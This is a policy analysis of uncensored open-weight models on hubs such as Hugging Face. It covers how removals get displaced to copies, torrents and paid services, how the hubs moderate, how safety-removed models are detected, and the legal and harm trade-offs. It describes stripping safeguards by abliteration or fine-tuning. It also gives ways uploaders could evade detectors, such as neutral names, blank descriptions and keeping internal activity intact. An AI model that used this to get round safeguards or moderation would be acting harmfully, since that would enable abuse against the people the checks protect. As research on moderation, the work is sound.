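| Repackaged copy on the same hub | Usually one search | Often smaller than the original, and fast | Familiar site, unfamiliar account | None beyond the usual |
| Another hub | Easy for people who know the hub | Same size, speed varies | Unfamiliar site | Little |
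| Torrent (files shared directly between users) | Requires a listing that someone is still sharing | Same size, speed depends on who is sharing | Users can check the file if they trust the listing | Some, plus a separate program |
| Paid service | One web search | No download | The company may see the conversations | Almost none |
| Altering an ordinary model | The starting model is easy to find | Large download, then processing time | Users control the result | The most, plus suitable hardware |

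A copy on the same hub is the easiest substitute for someone who wants the files. Moving to another hub is harder, though Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on smaller hubs under the same names.

A paid service can be even easier to use than a download. 10a Labs reports that Venice.ai charges $0.20 for every million tokens (roughly 750,000 English words) that users send to its main uncensored model. Some services let people try such models for free. According to *Uncensored AI Chat*, one company's promotional page, visitors can choose from 128 models, 15 of them uncensored, without signing up. People who switch to these services no longer appear in any hub's download counts, so a study that looked only for downloads of copies would count them as having given up and underestimate displacement.

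Torrents and self-made models take more effort and probably appeal mainly to determined users. But much of that effort is needed only once. Someone who learns to use torrents after one removal will find it easier to get the next model, so repeated removals could become less effective.

### The disappearance of Triangle104

10a Labs claims that removal "at the producer tier does not meaningfully reduce availability", because other people have already copied the models. Its example is Triangle104, an account that published 936 repackaged copies of uncensored models, or 11 percent of those in the study. The account and its models disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data. 10a Labs does not say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed them.

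The example doesn't fit the claim well. Triangle104 repackaged other people's models, so its disappearance left the originals in place. The example is instead a test of whether other accounts had compressed the same models. 10a Labs says the 936 copies persist elsewhere but doesn't report having looked for them.

Subtracting 936 from the 8,164 copies in the study lowers the average only slightly, from 2.4 copies per original to about 2.1. But the copies were unevenly spread. Models from huihui-ai had more than nine each, while many others had one or none, so some models may have lost their only compressed version. That would matter a great deal if, as 10a Labs argues, a model nobody has compressed is not really available to most application developers.

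The study covered only one hub, so it may have missed some copies, but even a complete list would not show how many people used them. Displacement (d) is roughly a × s, where a is the chance that a suitable substitute exists and s is the share of users who find and use it when it does. 10a Labs' data provide some evidence about a but do not measure s. If 90 percent of Triangle104's users wanted a model that had another copy, but only 40 percent of those people found and used it, displacement would be 0.36. The removal would then have reduced downloads by 64 percent, even though nearly all the models remained available. If 95 percent had found and used the other copy, the reduction would have been about 15 percent.

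Hugging Face could estimate both numbers. It could check which of the 936 copies had an equivalent on another account, then measure whether downloads of those equivalents rose after Triangle104 disappeared. If Triangle104's copies had been getting 50,000 downloads a month and the equivalents gained 40,000 a month, displacement within the hub would be about 0.8.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

In August 2024 the AI company Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that the model had been particularly implicated in producing child sexual abuse images. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the Stanford researcher David Thiel had called for models that could still produce such images to be withdrawn.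 Runway called its decision a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, so it is unclear whether these concerns played a part.

Runway took down its own page, but other people's copies stayed on the same hub. In the thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, the user aki0327 asked for help with the error, and another user replied with the name of a repository with the same content. In a separate warning, muhammad-mujtaba-ai said the original was gone and told people to use another copy.

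Some users had deliberately preserved the model. ZXC172 uploaded a copy labeled archival and noted that the model was several generations out of date. hyliu uploaded a 15.2-gigabyte backup. According to PromptLayer, another archive contains an exact copy of the original file. People could also use the model without downloading it through DeepInfra, a hosting company that offered it as an online service.

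Switching to a copy therefore took one search or one forum post. A large share of active users probably switched, but there seem to be no figures. Downloads may still have fallen, because programs that requested the original by name stopped working until someone edited them, and people may not have bothered to fix old ones. People who wanted the model to make illegal images had more reason to look for a copy than people following an old tutorial.

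The case provides little evidence about what would happen if a hub banned a model outright, because Hugging Face allowed the copies and users did not need another hub or a torrent. Even the volunteers who saved Civitai's likeness models stored them mainly on Hugging Face.

### Torrent collections

A torrent is hard to remove because no central site has to store the file, but it works only while at least one person with a complete copy keeps sharing it. Torrents can spread a popular model quickly, as happened when LLaMA leaked.

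Several torrent collections of open models appeared in 2026. *Torrenting emerges as a legal, decentralized alternative for downloading AI models*, a short summary on an aggregator site, links interest in them to worries about Hugging Face's future under a new owner. The best-documented collection is LibreAGI, a members-only site that accepts people by application or invitation. Alvy (2026), in *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial*, compared it to Noah's ark because it aims to preserve the models most at risk of disappearing.

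In a Korean forum post, *LibreAGI* (2026), Park examined the site's public catalogue on December 1. It had 33 entries totalling about 936 gigabytes, and 23 of them were uncensored models. All the originals were still on Hugging Face without a gate. These models were easier to get from the hub, so the collection shows that people are preparing for removals, but it is not evidence that removals have already driven users to torrents.

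The collection is also tiny, with 23 uncensored entries, equal to about 0.2 percent of the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs found. But it could preserve obscure models better than an ordinary torrent site, because members earn credit for sharing files and get four times as much when theirs is the only copy. Park also found that the catalogue's details matched Hugging Face's original files, so members can check that a file has not been altered, although this doesn't show that the original was safe.

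None of these collections seems to have published figures on how many people are sharing their files. LibreAGI's members can see how many copies of each model exist, but the public catalogue does not show this, and Park could not check whether anyone was sharing the files. Another site, Llama Garden, has a button for reporting that a listed model cannot be downloaded because nobody is sharing it, so its operators evidently expect some listed models to be unavailable.

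Pirate Face, a third collection, advertises links that "can never be taken down", but a link is useless if everyone who has the file stops sharing it. Recent additions on its front page include ordinary models from Microsoft and Amazon as well as uncensored ones, so counting its listings would overstate its role in spreading dangerous models. Hugging Bay offers files that it hosts itself, which makes it faster to use than an abandoned torrent but gives authorities or hosting companies a central target.

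Some torrents also depend on the hub they are meant to replace. According to the aggregator's summary, Llama Garden's torrents can fetch files from Hugging Face. That helps when few users are sharing a model, but if Hugging Face removed the model, the torrent would depend entirely on people who already had a copy.

Speed is another limit. LibreAGI's uncensored entries average about 17 gigabytes. If only one person is sharing such a file and can upload 20 megabits per second, one download takes just under two hours, and several people downloading at once would share that speed. A hub delivering 200 megabits per second would take about 11 minutes. These speeds are illustrative, and a two-hour wait would not stop a determined user.

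Torrents of uncensored models date back to at least June 2024. A Hugging Face page shows one person's collection from that month, which included Dolphin and abliterated models. It listed only five models and had one follower, and its owner had not updated it ten months later. The new collections could fade in the same way, or they could grow quickly if a large hub started removing models.

Measuring displacement would require torrent sites to publish completed downloads as well as active sharers. The number of sharers shows whether a model is available, but completed downloads better indicate how many people obtained it.

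### The closure of kino.to

Like the Parler study, *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) used Nielsen browsing records. It examined kino.to, an illegal German streaming site that police seized on June 8, 2011. The site had 79 percent of the visits in its market. It mostly linked to films stored on other sites, so nearly all the films stayed online after it closed.

The researchers had records for 5,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom. They compared changes in Germany with changes in the other countries, where almost nobody used kino.to.

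Former users of kino.to reduced their visits to piracy sites by only about 27 percent. If kino.to had accounted for 79 percent of their visits, the same as its share of the whole market, the drop without any replacement would have been 79 percent. On that assumption, they replaced about two thirds of the lost visits (d = 1 − 27/79 = 0.66). The site's share among its own users must have been at least that high, but even a share of 100 percent would raise d only to 0.73.

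These values are rough. The 27 percent average counts occasional and heavy users equally, so displacement measured in total visits could be different. It also covers June to December as a whole. The largest drop came in the first five weeks, and total visits had almost returned to their earlier level by the end of the year, so displacement measured then would have been higher.

The study also reports that piracy in Germany fell by 4.5 percent overall. This figure is the average change for everyone in the German sample, rather than the drop in total visits, and 83 percent of those people had never used kino.to.

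Knowing about other sites made switching easier. About 43 percent of kino.to's users already used at least one other piracy site, and they increased their visits to such sites more than other users. A new site opened four weeks after the raid and immediately took about 20 percent of the market. By week eight, two sites each had about a third of the visits and many smaller ones shared the rest, so the police no longer had one dominant site to close.

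The raid's publicity may also have attracted new users. Among Germans who had never visited kino.to, those who read news about the shutdown increased their visits to piracy sites by about 35 percent. The increase came mainly from readers of articles that named alternatives or said that viewers were unlikely to face legal trouble. This group had only 100 people, and some may have found the articles because they were already looking for free films. But if the effect is real, a well-publicised ban on uncensored models could alert people who had never heard of them.

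### Blocking one site or many

Courts in the United Kingdom ordered internet providers to block piracy sites in several waves. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, compared three of them:

| Wave | Sites newly blocked | Visits to other piracy sites | Visits to paid streaming services |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | Rose for torrent sites | No lasting change |
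| November 2013 | 19 | Fell for file-hosting sites, with no sign of a fall for torrent sites | Up 8% |
| November 2014 | 53 | Fell | Up 7% to 12% |

The researchers compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. The percentages in the last column are for people who had used the blocked sites. Visits to the blocked sites fell by roughly 80 to 95 percent in each wave, so the blocks worked technically. After the 2012 block, however, the Pirate Bay's users visited other torrent sites more often. Some also began using a VPN, a service that can hide a user's location and so get around a block.

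Visits to unblocked piracy sites fell after the 2014 wave. Danaher and colleagues think that some of the blocked sites had linked to films stored elsewhere, so blocking them also reduced visits to the sites that stored the films. The 2013 results support this explanation, because visits fell for the file-hosting sites that such sites link to but not for torrent sites. If the blocks had mainly frightened people away from piracy, both kinds should have lost visitors.

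The size of the 2014 fall is uncertain, and Danaher and colleagues make no claim about it, because the heaviest users were already visiting other piracy sites less before the blocks, and people selected for unusually heavy use tend to use less later anyway. The increase in paid streaming is more convincing because neither problem would produce it.

The waves differed in more than the number of blocked sites. Netflix launched in the UK in January 2012, and legal streaming was more established by 2014, so people who lost their usual sites that year had a better legal option. The earlier blocks also remained in force, so the 2014 wave left users with fewer familiar sites than blocking 53 sites alone would have. The study covered only three months after each wave, and users may have found new sites later. The researchers belong to the same film-industry-funded centre as Sivan and colleagues.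 According to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, Danaher says the centre guarantees the right to publish whatever the results are.

A simple model shows why a single block can fail where a large one works. Suppose that there are ten equally popular sources and each user knows three of them, chosen at random. A user has to search for a new source only if all three are blocked:

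| Sources blocked | Users who lose every source they know |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 8 | 47% |
| 9 | 70% |

Blocking the first source affects nobody for long, and blocking half the sources still leaves 92 percent of users with one they know. Most of the effect comes from the last few blocks. Real users mostly know the same popular sources, so blocking those first would work better than the table suggests. Some users who lose every source will find a new one, so the percentages are an upper limit on the reduction.

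Removing the files themselves can work even when only one site closes. Megaupload stored more than 25 petabytes (25 million gigabytes) of mostly pirated files, and links to them on other sites stopped working when the US government shut it down in 2012. Danaher and colleagues cite a study that found digital revenue from Hollywood films rose 6.5 to 8.5 percent afterwards. Aguiar and colleagues report that two of Megaupload's competitors also restricted downloads within days, but they cite other research that found new file-hosting sites entered the market faster than before.

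### What coordination could achieve for models

Like Megaupload, Hugging Face stores the files itself, but its models have many independent copies. Removing one model or account leaves most users with a familiar alternative on the same site, as in the Stable Diffusion case. Removing all uncensored models would be closer to closing kino.to. If users reacted as kino.to's did, about two thirds would switch to another source and downloads would fall by about a third (R = 1 − 0.66 = 0.34).

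The true reduction could be smaller, because uncensored models have no close legal equivalent and users only need to find a copy once. But large files and the risk of malware could make some people give up sooner than they would with a film.

Restricting the same models on Hugging Face, Ollama and ModelScope at once should reduce displacement further, because many users would no longer know where to look. Hubs could also remove lists and indexes that direct people to copies elsewhere. The UK results suggest that this can reduce visits even to unblocked sites. But coordination between hubs would not affect paid services or people who alter a model themselves. The piracy studies have no equivalent of altering a model.

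## How do hubs decide which models to restrict?

To restrict uncensored models as a group, a hub's staff have to decide whether the rules cover them and then find them among millions of others. Hugging Face's rules leave open whether uncensored models are covered. Lin and colleagues write that Hugging Face does not proactively restrict these models and acts only when users report them.

### What the content policy covers

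Hugging Face's April 2025 content policy prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The policy had not changed by October 21, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

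It is unclear whether the policy covers a model that simply refuses nothing. Lin and colleagues treat uploading an uncensored model as a violation. Stokel-Walker points out that someone who removes a model's safeguards has not necessarily designed it for attacks. The ban on generating malicious code does little to settle the question, because almost any model that can write programs can write a harmful one, so a broad reading would cover many ordinary models too.

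Whatever a model's purpose, the policy also requires people, before uploading it, to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that someone could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Many uncensored models seem to fail this requirement. When Lin and colleagues tested a sample of models with harmful requests, the uncensored ones answered 66 percent of those about child abuse without refusing, compared with 21 percent for ordinary models. But Hugging Face does not seem to have said that removing a model's safeguards breaks this rule.

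Hugging Face could restrict uncensored models without changing its policy, because a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* lets it moderate other types of content as machine learning advances. Uploaders therefore cannot tell in advance what it will remove.

Gorwa and Veale argue that models are hard to moderate because they are both content and tools. Moderators can judge a video by watching it, and they can judge some models in much the same way. For example, an image add-on trained on pictures of one celebrity has a fixed subject. But the same general-purpose language model can help a novelist write a violent scene and help a criminal write a threat, so moderators cannot tell from inspecting it how it will be used.

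GitHub, which hosts code, has stricter rules for synthetic media than for security tools. Under its rules, it allows software for studying malware and security flaws, and restricts such software only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. But it prohibits projects that are designed for making sexually explicit images of people without their consent, or that even suggest this use, and it considers how a project is configured and marketed. One reason for the difference may be that security tools have many legitimate users. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse malware from a 2026 attack on its systems after other companies' models refused to help, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

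### The GLM-5.3 removal

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, a newer model in the same series. The uploader, Audnai, had put "abliterated for offensive cyber" in the altered model's name. This seems to have been an easy case, because the policy prohibits that purpose.

But similar models stayed online. In November, Stokel-Walker found another abliterated GLM-5.3 model from Audnai, whose name did not mention attacks. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and Audnai claimed the model refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. A different account offered a third version of GLM-5.3, which it described as built for offensive cybersecurity. The makers said they had tested it by having it generate working ransomware and programs that record what people type. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and not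 the others.

The company may not have known about the other models, or it may have had a reason it did not disclose. If the company based its decision on the name, uploaders can easily avoid the rule by giving the same files a blander name. Removing models that advertise attacks could still deter some people who search for such models.

People who work with these models disagree about whether a hub should host them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing safeguards merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but distinguished that from distributing the results on a mass scale without restriction. Andrew Arditi, who helped discover how abliteration works, said he felt torn.

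A hub could also restrict models by capability, a criterion that none of the clauses quoted above mentions. Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. An uncensored version of a model like that is more useful to an attacker than one of a small model from 2023. If Hugging Face restricted only altered versions of the most capable models, it would have far fewer models to review, though it would need to raise the threshold or add models to its list as new ones came out.

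### What the warning label measures

Lin and colleagues found the "Not For All Audiences" label on 1,916 of their 11,598 uncensored models, or 16.52 percent. They interpret the label as a sign that Hugging Face had flagged those models for violating its policy. Adding it is one of the steps the company can take after a report, according to ConductAtlas. But Hugging Face says that uploaders can also add the label themselves, and that the model's owner has to approve it if somebody else proposes it through the site's normal process. Hugging Face's own staff therefore probably labelled fewer than 16.52 percent of the models.

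The figure isn't a good measure of enforcement for other reasons too. It leaves out any models Hugging Face had already removed, and Lin and colleagues' definition includes official releases such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which few people would expect moderators to label. The figure does show that about five in six of the models had no such warning on their pages.

Hugging Face's reporting process may discourage some complaints. Reporting a model opens a public discussion on the model's page, according to the company's *Moderation*, and a person who finds a model trained on their own face may not want to draw attention to it. The company also accepts private reports. In *Illegal or restricted content*, the staff member no-mad told the owners of an online demo that a private report had led staff to images that broke the rules. The owners could still edit the demo while it was flagged, and no-mad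 offered to reinstate it once they had removed the images or added safeguards.

Harmful models can stay online even when the rules against them are clear. Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without the subject's consent, but Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. A simple search could have found them because their filenames were explicit.

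The company's decisions have also been inconsistent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company had removed several models that could make the Chinese president appear to sing but still hosted ones that did the same for Joe Biden. A co-founder who removed one of the Xi models cited rules against political uses and impersonation, which seem to apply equally to the Biden models.

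### An audit of image tools

Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, demos that let people use a model in a web browser without downloading it. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report by the research organisation AI Forensics, tested whether people could use Spaces to make nude images of others without their consent.

For the first test, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks on June 25, 2026. They had a language model read the source code of those that produced images or videos. Only 3 percent showed signs of checking the output for explicit content, and none checked what users had typed or uploaded. These figures may slightly understate the safeguards, because a Space can run a model with its own safeguards, and the language model may have misread some of the code.

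In the second test, the researchers asked the nine models behind Hugging Face's highest-ranked image-editing Spaces to make a clothed woman in an AI-generated picture topless. Seven did so at the first attempt, so the missing checks in the Spaces matter.

For the third test, the researchers published image-editing Spaces of their own and recorded what people asked for. The Spaces never produced an image and returned an error message instead. In one week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, which a language model then classified:

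| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. Women were the targets in 95 percent of the requests to undress or sexualise someone. Only 3.6 percent of requests involved a recognisable person, so a hub that protected only celebrities would fail to protect nearly all the people in these pictures. Some of those people may have been AI-generated.

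Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73 percent a lower bound on the share of requests that were sexual, because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. The figure could also be too high for image-editing Spaces in general. People whose sexual requests fail on the most popular tools have more reason to try an unknown one than people with ordinary requests do. Some people who got an error message may also have reworded their request and been counted again. Even if the true share were half as large, more than a third of requests would be sexual.

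A Space is easier to control than a model because it runs on Hugging Face's servers. If the company closes a Space, people can no longer use it there, but they can look for another tool or run a copy of the code themselves. Hugging Face could also require every image-editing Space to use a filter, without judging each developer's intentions. The few Spaces that did check their output mostly used a free filter that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion.

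Tags can make harmful tools easier to find. Bouchaud and Semenzin found that a search for Spaces tagged as not safe for work returned tools for undressing people. A hub that labels such tools should therefore also remove the label from its search filters, so that people can't use it to find them.

### Ways to find uncensored models

Some harmful models have revealing names, but hubs need other methods to find the rest. Lin and colleagues compared three methods on 2,436 text models, half of them uncensored. Searching each model's details for terms such as "uncensored" classified 74 percent of the models correctly. Having the language model Llama 3.3 read those details classified 85 percent correctly. Their own classifier, which also uses family links between models and datasets, classified 98.9 percent correctly.

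The keyword search must have wrongly flagged about half of the ordinary models, perhaps because companies often warn in a model's description that it could produce offensive text. The averages that Lin and colleagues report imply that the search either did this or missed about half of the uncensored models, and that nearly all of its errors were of one kind. It can't have missed half of the uncensored models, because most of those in the test had an "uncensored" tag.

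These error rates may not hold for a whole hub. The ordinary models in the test came from established organisations that described their safety training, whereas many models on Hugging Face have little or no description. The classifier had trouble with models that had neither a description nor links to other models, and uploaders who wanted to evade the classifier could leave both out.

File fingerprints almost never flag the wrong file, but they find only exact copies, so they miss a model once someone compresses it or converts it to another format.

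A more ambitious method examines a model's internal activity. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that gives a model pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. In most models with safeguards, the two kinds of request produce clearly different activity. If the activity is similar, the model probably has no safeguards. The scanner does not rely on anything the uploader wrote, and compressing one of the models to 4 bits barely changed its scores.

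Messenger tested the scanner on 14 models, each time setting the thresholds using the other 13. It classified 10 correctly (71 percent). Two of the four errors were serious, because the scanner passed uncensored models that complied with nearly every harmful request:

- One was an abliterated version of Google's Gemma 2. A second check, which compares a model's internal activity with that of the original, detected the change. A hub can use this check only if it knows which model is the original.
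- The other was an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 that someone had made through further training. Both checks missed it, because the training had changed the model's answers but not the activity that the scanner measures.

Another error came from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which the test counted as an ordinary model but the scanner flagged as lacking safeguards. The flag was arguably correct, because the model complied with 95 percent of harmful requests, compared with 82 percent for one of the openly uncensored Dolphin models. A hub that restricted every model that answers harmful requests would have to restrict this official release by a major company, while a hub that restricted only models altered to remove safeguards would leave it up even though it behaves much like them.

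| Method | Correct in tests | How an uploader could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords in names, tags and descriptions | 74% of 2,436 models | Use neutral words |
| Language model reading the details | 85% of 2,436 models | Leave the description blank |
| Classifier using family links and descriptions | 98.9% of 2,436 models | Leave out the links and the description |
| File fingerprint | No comparable test | Change or compress the file |
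| Scan of internal activity | 71% of 14 models | Remove safeguards in a way that keeps the activity intact |

The scanner's percentage is not comparable with the others, because 14 models are too few for a precise estimate and Messenger chose them to include different ways of removing safeguards.

Scanning every model would be expensive but possible for a large company. The scan itself takes 10 to 40 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, but Lin and colleagues estimate that installing a model takes at least 10 minutes. At that rate, 100 machines would need about seven months to process 3 million models. A hub could reduce the work by scanning only language models or only models with more than a few downloads.

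### Small error rates and millions of models

Even an accurate detector would flag many ordinary models, because uncensored ones are such a small share of the total. Suppose that a hub has 3 million models, that 15,000 of them (0.5 percent) are uncensored, and that a detector finds 99 percent of those. The number of ordinary models it flags depends on its false-positive rate, which is the share of ordinary models that it wrongly flags:

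| False-positive rate | Uncensored models flagged | Ordinary models flagged | Share of flagged models that are uncensored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14,850 | 2,985 | 83% |
| 1% | 14,850 | 29,850 | 33% |
| 10% | 14,850 | 298,500 | 5% |

Lin and colleagues' classifier had a false-positive rate of roughly 1 percent in their test. At that rate, two thirds of the flagged models would be ordinary. If the hub removed all flagged models automatically, it would take down about 30,000 by mistake. If staff instead spent 10 minutes reviewing each one, they would need about 7,450 hours, or roughly four people working full-time for a year.

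A hub can avoid most of these errors by narrowing the search first, as 10a Labs did. It counted 5,367 of its 17,727 candidates as false positives. A detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate that checked only the 17,727 candidates would wrongly flag about 54 of those 5,367 ordinary models. Candidates would probably be harder to classify than typical models, so the real number could be several times higher. Staff would still have to review the roughly 12,300 flagged models to find the mistakes, but at 10 minutes each this would take about 2,050 hours instead of 7,450. However, the hub would miss any uncensored model that the first search missed.

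The harm from a mistake also depends on the measure. If a hub wrongly removes an ordinary model, programs that rely on it break, but if the hub wrongly leaves it off the trending list, the model loses some visitors. A hub could therefore downrank models automatically and require a person to confirm each removal. PyPI's quarantine follows a similar principle.

### Legal duties

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which Hugging Face's policy refers to, applies to online services that host users' content. It does not require hosts to monitor everything people upload, but a host can become liable for illegal content if it knows about the content and does not act quickly. A clear complaint therefore matters more than a general suspicion. Publishing an uncensored language model does not seem to be illegal in itself in the EU, so a complaint that a model refuses nothing probably would not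 oblige a hub to remove it.

The EU's Digital Services Act influences how hubs restrict models more than which models they restrict. A host must give uploaders its reasons for removing their content or reducing its visibility, so a hub cannot lawfully downrank a model in secret. All but the smallest platforms must also send these explanations to a public EU database, and must describe the main factors that determine their rankings. Researchers could use these records to study downranking on hubs if hubs file them in enough detail.

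The strictest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act, such as assessing the risks a service creates for society, apply only to platforms that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Nvidia puts the number of Hugging Face users at 18 million worldwide, far below that threshold, although the act also counts visitors without an account.

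The EU has gone further on tools that digitally undress people. On June 16, 2026, the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to create sexual images of people without their consent, or that lack reasonable safeguards against creating such images. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Bouchaud and Semenzin reported in July that it was due to take effect on December 2, 2026, but that the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, still had to formally adopt it.

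According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the ban targets the companies that develop such systems and the people who use them to make intimate images of real people. A hub's obligations are less clear. EU law distinguishes between an AI model and an AI system, which usually combines a model with something like a user interface. A Space that generates fake nudes of people in a browser seems to be a system, and it runs on Hugging Face's servers. A downloadable file of weights fits that definition less clearly. The ban may therefore put more pressure on hubs to moderate their online demos than to remove models.

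An earlier EU directive, from 2024, requires member states to make it a crime by June 2027 to share manipulated sexual images without consent. It is aimed at the people who make and share the images.

Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required many platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. This could apply to an image in a Space's gallery, but not to a model that can produce such images. Congress has not passed a law specifying which open-weight models hubs must restrict. Civitai banned models of real people mainly because of pressure from payment companies.

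The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 intensified the American debate over open-weight AI. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI* reported that the US was then considering a ban on such models, even though Hugging Face had relied on one to respond to the attack. A ban would be much broader than any hub's own restrictions, because it would also cover models whose safeguards are intact. It could leave people fewer ordinary models to turn into uncensored ones, but only if developers in other countries, especially China, also stopped publishing weights.

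## Do fewer downloads mean less danger?

If a hub cuts downloads of uncensored models by a third, harm probably falls by less than a third, because the people who give up are likely to be less dangerous, on average, than the people who don't. Someone who stops at the first obstacle usually had little reason to want the model, while someone planning a crime has a reason to keep looking.

Suppose 1,000 people a month want an uncensored model. Casual users make up 950 of them, and they mostly find models through search and rarely look elsewhere. The other 50 are determined, and most of them already have a link or know the model's name. The hub hides the model from search, which stops 80 percent of the people who would have found it that way.

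| | Casual users | Determined users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per month | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Share who come through search (p) | 0.6 | 0.2 | |
| Share of those whom the restriction blocks (e) | 0.8 | 0.8 | |
| Share of deterred users who get it elsewhere (d) | 0.2 | 0.9 | |
| Net reduction (R) | 38.4% | 1.6% | 36.6% |
| People who go without | 365 | 1 | 366 |

The hub's staff would see uptake fall by more than a third and might call the measure a success, even though about 49 of the 50 determined users would still get the model. Determined users would also make up 7.8 percent of the people who obtained it, up from 5 percent.

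All these values are invented. The 0.9 may be too high, because most of the people who wanted a pirated film in Sivan and colleagues' experiment gave up on piracy when the links were hard to find. But a person planning a fraud would probably search for longer.

### Deepfakes and biological weapons

How much harm the hub prevents depends on which group causes it. With the same reductions of 38.4 and 1.6 percent, the results are:

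| Share of harm that casual users cause | Reduction in total harm |
|---|---|
| 90% | 34.7% |
| 50% | 20.0% |
| 10% | 5.3% |
| 0% | 1.6% |

Sexual deepfakes probably belong near the top of the table. Making one takes little skill or planning, and a single image can seriously harm the person in it. About six in ten of the requests that AI Forensics recorded on its test Spaces were to undress or sexualise someone. Many of the people making them may have been trying out whatever tool they came across. If so, deterring casual users would protect many people.

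Fewer downloads would probably reduce the harm from biological weapons relatively little, because a few capable attackers could cause nearly all of it. Even a small reduction might be worthwhile. If the chance of an attack that kills a million people were one in a thousand each year, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, and a 1.6 percent reduction would save 16 lives a year on average. But nobody can estimate displacement among such attackers (how many would get the model elsewhere) well enough to distinguish a 1.6 percent reduction from none.

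The two groups also leave out people who want to do serious harm but lack the skill. A model may help them more than it helps an expert, who already knows most of what it could explain. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports a similar worry among security researchers about GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because a cheap and capable open-weight model makes it easier for hackers to automate attacks. Unskilled attackers may be easier to deter than skilled ones, since they are less likely to know where else to look. If half of them came through search (p = 0.5) and 60 percent of those who were blocked found another source (d = 0.6), hiding the model would reduce their uptake by 16 percent, ten times the figure for the determined users above.

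### What a model adds without its safeguards

A model is only useful for a harmful request if its safeguards let it answer and it is able to answer well. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj gave 20 modified models unsafe requests, such as for election disinformation or criminal instructions. These models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests on average, and unmodified models with 19.2 percent. (10a Labs quotes 74.1 percent for modified models, from an earlier version of the paper.) Size made little difference to compliance, and some modified models with 14 billion weights complied at least as often as models with 70 billion.

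A model can comply with a request and still give a useless answer, so a fourfold increase in compliance does not mean a fourfold increase in harm. The research group FAR.AI therefore measured abilities as well in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. It tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights on biochemical and cyber tasks, before and after removing their safeguards. Removing the safeguards increased dangerous capabilities more in larger models.

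The two results are compatible. A small uncensored model may answer almost anything but know little about how to make a pathogen. A large model knows more, so its safeguards have more dangerous information to block. This supports restricting uncensored models by capability.

Most of the uncensored models on offer are fairly small. 10a Labs found that 41 percent of the uncensored repositories in its study held models with 3 billion to 8 billion weights, which run on ordinary laptops. A model with 405 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, so its users need expensive hardware or a rented server. People willing to go to that trouble are probably hard to deter. A hub could therefore cut downloads sharply by restricting small models and still have little effect on the most dangerous uses.

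Small models can still be dangerous, however. Sokhansanj cites researchers who showed that someone could get basic malware from an uncensored model, then use a more capable model with its safeguards intact to develop that malware into ransomware.

### GLM-5.3 and cyberattacks

The most detailed evidence about a recent model comes from Anthropic, which tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected users, so that they could find and fix software flaws before attackers had anything similar.

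The main test was to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, for known bugs in the Chrome browser. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. On another 100 tasks, which involved taking control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 completed four and Mythos Preview six. GLM-5.2, released a few months earlier, completed none.

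An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This shows that the model can save an expert a lot of work, but not that a beginner could get the same result with it.

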